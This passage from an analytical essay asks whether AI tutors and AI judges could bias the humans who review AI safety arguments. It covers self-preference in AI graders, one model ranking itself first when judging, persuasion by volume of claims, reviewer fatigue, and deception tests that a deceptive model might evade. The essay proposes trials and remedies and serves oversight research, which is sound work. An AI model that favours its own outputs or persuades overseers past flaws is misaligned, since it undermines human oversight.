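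Like these news stories, a safety argument discusses what might be wrong with a company's product. If developers train their own staff with their own models, both tutor and trainee could come to judge the company's problems too leniently. But judging technical evidence is very different from discussing a billing dispute or a lawsuit. Finke and Casper found no sign that the grading models favored answers by their makers' models. However, the graders didn't know who had written each answer, whereas a reviewer of a safety case would normally know whose system it was about.

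Models also seem to favor AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what kind of company to start. The questions didn't mention AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This may not be a bias, because nobody knows how often good advice would include AI.

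Their other tests compared the models' estimates with actual figures. On average, models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised a model's estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programs award, by about 28% more than for other computing programs. All 11 models were biased in the same direction in both tests.

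These results are about whether AI is lucrative and popular, and someone can believe both and still think a particular system is dangerous. The leaning toward AI could matter more when a safety argument relies on AI to fix the problem, for example by having one model watch another for bad behavior. A reviewer with an inflated view of AI's abilities might accept such an argument too easily, but Trabelsi and colleagues didn't test this.

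### Persuasion and fatigue

An AI's safety argument could also win approval because it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about UK policy. On a 100-point scale, the AI changed people's views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen and researched the issues in advance. In a separate test, it raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers.

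The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners who heard more false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

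This is worrying because a safety case can easily contain hundreds of claims. But an alignment expert who has several weeks to study a document, and skeptical colleagues to discuss it with, is in a better position than a member of the public in a 14-minute chat. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

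When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, they also found that a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. That counts against premise 3, at least for a single conversation without later reinforcement. It counts less against premise 4, because an overseer has to be persuaded only on the day she approves a release.

Some overseers may stop looking closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. Agents produce more material than their users can follow, and constant requests for permission lead users to approve without much thought. In studies the paper reviews, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

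This position paper draws on other people's studies. Fatigue, like dependence, is a different problem from a learned preference, but it could make a learned preference more harmful. People who are short of time rely more on appearances, and a tutor might have taught them which appearances to trust.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human feedback, so poor oversight can affect the next model. If an overseer had learned her standards from an AI tutor, training on her approval might make the tutor's successor better at meeting those standards. Each generation could then produce arguments that were more convincing to people who share her standards but no sounder.

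### When the AI is right

If an AI's safety argument is correct, an overseer does no harm by approving it for poor reasons. Independent people also make mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were wrong and Claude Sonnet was right on 15.5% of questions, while the reverse was true on 12.7%. An overseer who learned from a good AI tutor might reject fewer sound arguments.

Shared blind spots do less harm as AI arguments improve. If 10 in 100 arguments have a fatal flaw, two reviewers will pass 2.8 bad arguments when 28% of flaws are missed by both, compared with 1.6 when 16% are. If only 1 in 100 is flawed, the figures are 0.28 and 0.16. But estimating how many arguments are flawed depends on finding the flaws. Overseers who share the AI's blind spots will find fewer of them, and may conclude that AI arguments have become reliable when they haven't.

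An approval is informative only if the overseer would have been less likely to approve a flawed argument. In terms of odds,

odds that the argument is sound, after approval = odds before × Pr(approve | sound) / Pr(approve | flawed)

Suppose an overseer approves 90% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones. Her approval then multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 3. If training leads her to approve 99% of sound arguments and 66% of flawed ones, her approval multiplies those odds by only 1.5, so it is weaker evidence even though she approves more of the sound arguments.

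The robot plans show a similar shift in real data. People accepted 10.3% of the unsafe plans without help and 18.8% with Sonnet's candidate answers, though they also became better at recognizing safe plans. Even if they had accepted every safe plan with this help, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a plan was safe by only 5.3. Without help, their approval would have raised the odds by more than that if they accepted at least 55% of the safe plans.

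An overseer judging an AI's argument needs evidence that would look different if the argument were wrong. Finding the argument convincing isn't enough, especially if she learned what is convincing from a similar AI. Suppose the argument relies on a test that found no deception in a new model. She should ask whether the same test catches models that researchers have trained to deceive. If it does, the clean result gives her some reason for confidence, though the new model might deceive in a different way. If nobody has checked, the argument may still be correct, but she can't distinguish it from a wrong one that reads equally well.

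## How to test and correct an AI tutor

A test of an AI tutor should detect a tutor that researchers have deliberately biased, just as a test for deception should detect models that researchers have trained to deceive. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or to have tracked how learners judge AI work after their lessons, but researchers could do both with existing methods.

### A trial of the whole argument

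Researchers could randomly assign several hundred novices to learn to assess safety arguments from an AI tutor, a human tutor or a set of books, with the same syllabus and number of hours. A few months after the lessons end, the novices would judge new arguments alone, without seeing who wrote them.

To prepare these arguments, experts take sound ones and plant a fatal flaw in half of them. The flaw might be a test for deception that a deceptive model could easily recognize. The experts then write two versions of every argument, one in an AI-typical style and one in the style of a human researcher, and each learner sees only one. If both versions have the same content, any difference in how often learners accept them comes from style. Someone would have to check carefully that the content matches, because a model can change a text's meaning while rewriting it, as Claude Haiku did when it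 reversed a student's reason while correcting her grammar.

The same trial can test each premise separately. The researchers can have the tutor judge the arguments itself (premise 1), record which examples it shows and which drafts it praises (premise 2), test the learners right after the lessons and again months later (premise 3), and count the flawed AI-typical arguments the learners accept (premise 4). If learners come to prefer AI-typical arguments but their tutor shows no such preference, the cause must be something else, such as getting used to AI prose.

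A fourth group should learn from a tutor the researchers have deliberately biased, for instance by having it show only AI-written examples and give AI-typical drafts higher marks. If even these learners show no shift, either people don't pick up this kind of preference or the test is too weak to detect it. In both cases, finding no shift among the ordinary AI tutor's learners would be little evidence that its teaching is unbiased. Afterward, the researchers should correct what the biased tutor taught this group.

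The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, it would need about 15.7 × (s/10)² learners in each group, where s is the standard deviation of their acceptance rates in percentage points. That is 63 learners per group if s is 20, but 227 if s is 38, as it was in one of the tissue experiments. Few fields could put 900 people through a year of expert training. The first trials would probably teach a narrow skill in a few hours, and their results might not hold for a long apprenticeship.

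### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy would be a poor measure of success, because it mixes up how well a learner can tell sound arguments from flawed ones with how readily she accepts arguments in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of sound arguments that she accepts and F the share of flawed ones. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

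where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.7) is about 0.52. A higher sensitivity means that she is better at telling the two kinds apart. A criterion of 0 means that she is as likely to reject a sound argument as to accept a flawed one, and a negative criterion means that she leans toward accepting.

The figures below are invented. Accuracy assumes that half the arguments are sound.

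| Stage and style | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before lessons, either style | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After lessons, AI-typical style | 95% | 40% | 77.5% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| After lessons, human style | 80% | 15% | 82.5% | 1.88 | 0.10 |

Her overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, so the course would look like a success on an ordinary exam. Her sensitivity improves almost equally for both styles. But she now accepts 40% of the flawed arguments in AI-typical style, up from 30%, because she has become much more lenient toward it. With her new sensitivity and a criterion of 0, she would accept only 17% of them.

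Her approval of an AI-typical argument is also hardly better evidence that the argument is sound than it was before the lessons. It now multiplies the odds of soundness by 95/40, or about 2.4, compared with 70/30, or about 2.3, before. For arguments in human style, the multiplier has risen to 5.3.

Being more lenient toward one style can be reasonable if arguments in that style are more often sound. If accepting an unsound argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the learner's verdicts after the lessons match those of someone who expects 79% of AI-typical arguments to be sound, but only 45% of human ones. That expectation would be wrong in the trial, where the true figure is 50% for both, but it might be right in her future job. The researchers could tell half the learners the true figure. If these learners then treat the two styles alike, the lessons changed their expectations, and accurate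 information can correct that. If they still favor the AI-typical style, they have probably come to like the style itself.

AI-typical style may also impress people who learned only from books, so the gap between the two criteria, here about 0.8, is evidence of a tutor's influence only to the extent that it is wider among the AI tutor's students than in the other groups.

### What a warning can do

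A remedy can correct a tutor's preference for its own outputs without affecting its preference for AI writing in general. The table gives rough judgments of which of these preferences each remedy might correct. These judgments are inferences from related experiments, since nobody seems to have tested the remedies on a tutor's preference for AI work.

| Remedy | Tutor's own outputs | Related models' outputs | AI writing in general |
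|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the student | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Changing a few words to hide the author | Partly | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Tutors from several developers | Partly | Partly | No |
| Better grading instructions | Unclear | Unclear | Slightly |
| Unaided practice first | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Outside standards | Yes, where they exist | Yes, where they exist | Yes, where they exist |

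The best evidence on warnings comes from the tissue task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which a fictitious AI again mislabeled one kind of sample. In the first, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. In the other two, with 198 and 243 adults, the warning was that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The table shows the share of critical samples each group got wrong.

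| Experiment and group | With the AI | Alone afterward |
|---|---|---|
| First, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First, no information | 29% | 19% |
| Second, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had been warned made fewer of the AI's errors once they were working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant in the first and third. In the third, warned people made 9 points more errors than people who had never had the AI, and unwarned people made 18 points more. While people were still using the AI, the warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third.

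Warnings also didn't clearly help with samples that were half dark and half light, which the AI had never labeled. In the second experiment, warned people classified 59% of these in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 66% of unwarned people, a difference that could easily be chance. These samples most resemble an open research question, because the rule doesn't settle them.

An AI's error rate doesn't show people where it is wrong. In the first experiment, students without any information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still followed its bad advice more than the other students did. A more specific warning, such as "this tutor overrates polished arguments", might work better and could cover any preference researchers have identified. But it might also make students overcorrect. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which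 people trusted a fair model less after a warning about bias. Students who overcorrected would reject sound arguments in a typical AI style, and this would appear in the trial as an unusually high criterion for that style.

### Hiding the author

Hiding who wrote an answer is meant to reduce the tutor's bias before it reaches the student. Removing the model's name is not enough, because seven of the eight AI judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues still favored their own unlabeled answers when they had no grading criteria.

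Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the writing. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices, then judge their own answers against other models'. Before the judging, another model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. People who compared 500 of the original and altered explanations found no difference in quality.

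This small change made judges less able to recognize their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. It also affected judges more when the altered answer was their own than when it was another model's, which suggests that the new words hadn't simply made the answers worse. But the improvement was modest. When their own answers were wrong, Moonshot's Kimi K2 chose the correct rival answer 32% of the time instead of 29%, and Mistral Small chose it 34% instead of 27%.

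The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer. This strengthened the judge's preference for its own wrong answers. The two answers now differed mainly in content, and the judge agreed with its own. Style still affected the three stronger models, which were more likely to choose a rival's correct answer when it came with an explanation they had written.

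Changing a few words in a text might weaken a tutor's self-preference where it depends on the tutor recognizing its own writing, and perhaps some of its preference for writing by related models. It would do little about a preference for AI writing in general, because an AI-written text is still AI-typical after two words are replaced with synonyms. Rewriting every example in one style would do more, because human and AI writing would then look alike to the tutor. But if a model did the rewriting, students would see only AI-typical prose and might learn to regard it as the only good style.

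### Tutors from several developers

Using tutors from several developers should help if each favors its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this for four families of models from 2024. They compared how much support a family's answers got from its own judge with how much the same answers got from the other three judges:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

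Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a preference of 7.6 points. Across the families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge evaluated its own outputs. Comparing judges on the same answers keeps differences in answer quality from being mistaken for preference. When the researchers instead compared one judge's ratings of different families, Qwen's preference seemed to be 16 points and that of Yi, a Chinese model family, almost zero, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

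If a student had one tutor from each family, every family would get about the same extra credit, so these preferences would largely cancel out. But if all four tutors also favored AI work over human work by 10 points, she would encounter that preference in every lesson. The formula can't detect this shared preference because it compares AI judges only with one another.

Much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family seems to come from familiarity. On average, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove predictability caused the preference. If models from different developers come to write more alike, their text may become more familiar to one another, and mixing tutors would then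 do less to correct the bias.

Mixing developers also removes only some shared mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judge setups to check product data, found that errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula for effective judges given earlier, two tutors from the same family would count as 1.3 independent tutors, and two from different families as 1.5.

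In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. In the main test of 1,000 questions, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Agreement among nine AI tutors would be much weaker evidence than it appears, and a student could reasonably mistake it for near proof.

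A panel is still better than letting a model grade itself. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced GPT-5's bias toward its own faulty programs from a factor of 20 to 4. A tutor should also not vote on whether its own work becomes a model answer. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, recommends keeping the models being tested off the judging panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge to rank itself first, and it scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29.

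### Better grading instructions

Developers could instead try to make each tutor a fairer judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of instructing or combining AI judges on five models from 2024 and 2025. Besides a simple baseline, the methods included detailed grading criteria, step-by-step reasoning, swapping the order of the answers, and combinations of these.

The largest bias was toward formatting. The judges compared two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, but two people are too few to show what readers generally prefer.

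Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It may reduce self-preference even less, since self-preference didn't fall when Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer.

No method worked best in every test. On one set of answers already compared by people, the largest gains came from combining criteria, step-by-step reasoning and judging the answers in both orders. On a second set, where the worse answer was superficially appealing, the same combination made three of the five models less accurate, and step-by-step reasoning alone worked better for most of them. On the first set, the combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its bias toward formatting also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who checked only agreement would have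 released a tutor that judged answers better on average but was still as biased toward headings and lists. Checking only the learner's accuracy has the same problem.

These methods can weaken a general preference for AI writing only to the extent that it is a preference for features like formatting. Soumik also collected data on self-preference but doesn't report how much each method reduced it. Converting all texts to plain prose before the tutor judges them would be simpler and would completely remove formatting as a cue.

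### Practice and outside standards

Having students practice alone before they meet the tutor, so that they have a standard of their own, may not protect them from its errors. In all three warning experiments, everyone first classified 12 samples without the AI, with corrections on at least the first six, and many still picked up its error. In the 2023 experiments, classifying 40 samples alone didn't stop people from following the AI afterward. However, no experiment compared people with and without such practice, and a few minutes with colored squares is far less preparation than months of reading and argument.

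To help check whether an AI tutor has biased a student's judgment, she could judge 50 arguments before her first lesson, give her reasons, and judge them again a year later without seeing her old answers. If most of her changed verdicts favored the kinds of arguments AIs typically make, she and her teachers could examine those changes. Some would be improvements, so they would still need to know which arguments were sound.

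An outside standard is the only remedy here that addresses every kind of preference, as well as mistakes that all models share. Students could judge past research claims that later experiments confirmed or refuted, then learn the results. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, this kind of feedback made people much less likely to follow a model that was always wrong.

The choice of cases matters as much as the feedback. If 80% of the AI-typical cases in the course are sound but only half of the human ones are, a student who learns well from the feedback will become more lenient toward AI-typical arguments. Each style should have the same share of sound cases, so that she can't use style to predict whether a case is sound.

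An outside standard protects students only if something other than an AI applies it and the question already has a settled answer. On other questions, students would still depend on someone's judgment.

### The comparison with human teachers

Human teachers also favor their own school of thought, so a biased AI tutor is still worth using if it produces better overseers than the available alternatives. To test this, the trial needs a group with human tutors.

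Whether an AI tutor or a human tutor is better may depend on how much of the work students review is AI-typical. Suppose, with invented figures, that students with human tutors accept 25% of flawed arguments in either style, while students with an AI tutor accept 40% of the AI-typical ones and 15% of the human ones, as in the earlier example. The AI tutor's students then accept fewer flawed arguments overall if less than 40% of those arguments are AI-typical, and more if the share is higher. If the human tutors taught so poorly that their students accepted 45% of flawed arguments in either style, the AI tutor would be better whatever the share.

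The direction of a bias also matters, because an AI tutor could favor the systems its students will oversee. A professor who favors her own school may produce students who are too lenient toward its papers, but students from rival schools will often be eager to point out the flaws. If most of the field has learned from similar AI tutors, there may be no rival school to do this.

Kohli offers some evidence that people's mistakes overlap less than models' do. On the three sets of questions where the nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison favors people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so any mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. The annotators also weren't teachers, and professors who trained in the same department may agree far more than strangers do.

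The trial should therefore include many human tutors from different backgrounds, and AI tutors from more than one developer. It should also record whether the human tutors use AI to prepare their lessons. If most of them take their examples and comments from a language model, the two groups may turn out alike because both learned partly from AI.

### When AI helps to design the test

Writing hundreds of arguments in two styles is slow, so researchers would be tempted to have a model do it. The tutor's preferences could then bias the test meant to detect them.

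Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that models had an advantage on translation tests they wrote themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated them into English. An independent program scored the translations. On average, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher among the three on its own test than on the others' tests. When the model that wrote the test also scored the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

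The bias arose partly because each model wrote in its own habitual patterns, even on different topics and with instructions to vary the texts, and those patterns were easier for it to translate. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The researchers expect the effect to be much smaller in widely used languages, so an English test of safety arguments might be less biased. *Silencer* (2025) also found self-bias in tests that models wrote, and traced it to several causes that need separate remedies.

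If a model plants the flaws in a test of overseers, the greater danger is that it will probably plant only those it can recognize. Learners who had picked up its blind spots could then get full marks without being tested on the flaws the model misses, which are the ones that matter for premise 4.

People should decide which flaws to plant, keep the answer key, and include mistakes that AI reviewers are known to have missed. They should also choose the samples that define human style and decide before the trial which result would count against the tutor. A model could still prepare the versions for people to check, assign learners to groups at random, and write the statistical code, since mistakes in these tasks are easier to find.

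Some of these people should have learned the subject without an AI tutor. If AI tutoring becomes common, a field might have to keep training a small group from books and human teachers, partly to have people to compare with those taught by AI. Even this group will have read a lot of AI writing, so it will be only partly independent of AI.

Using judges to check other judges must eventually end with answers that don't depend on anyone's taste. Planted flaws provide such answers, because they are flaws however much the judges like the surrounding prose, but people can plant only flaws they already understand. To find others, researchers could ask the trial's learners to judge real, unsettled claims in alignment research, store the verdicts, and score them years later when experiments have settled some of the claims. The results would come too late to correct the tutor that taught those learners,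 but they could reveal a mistake that people and models now share.
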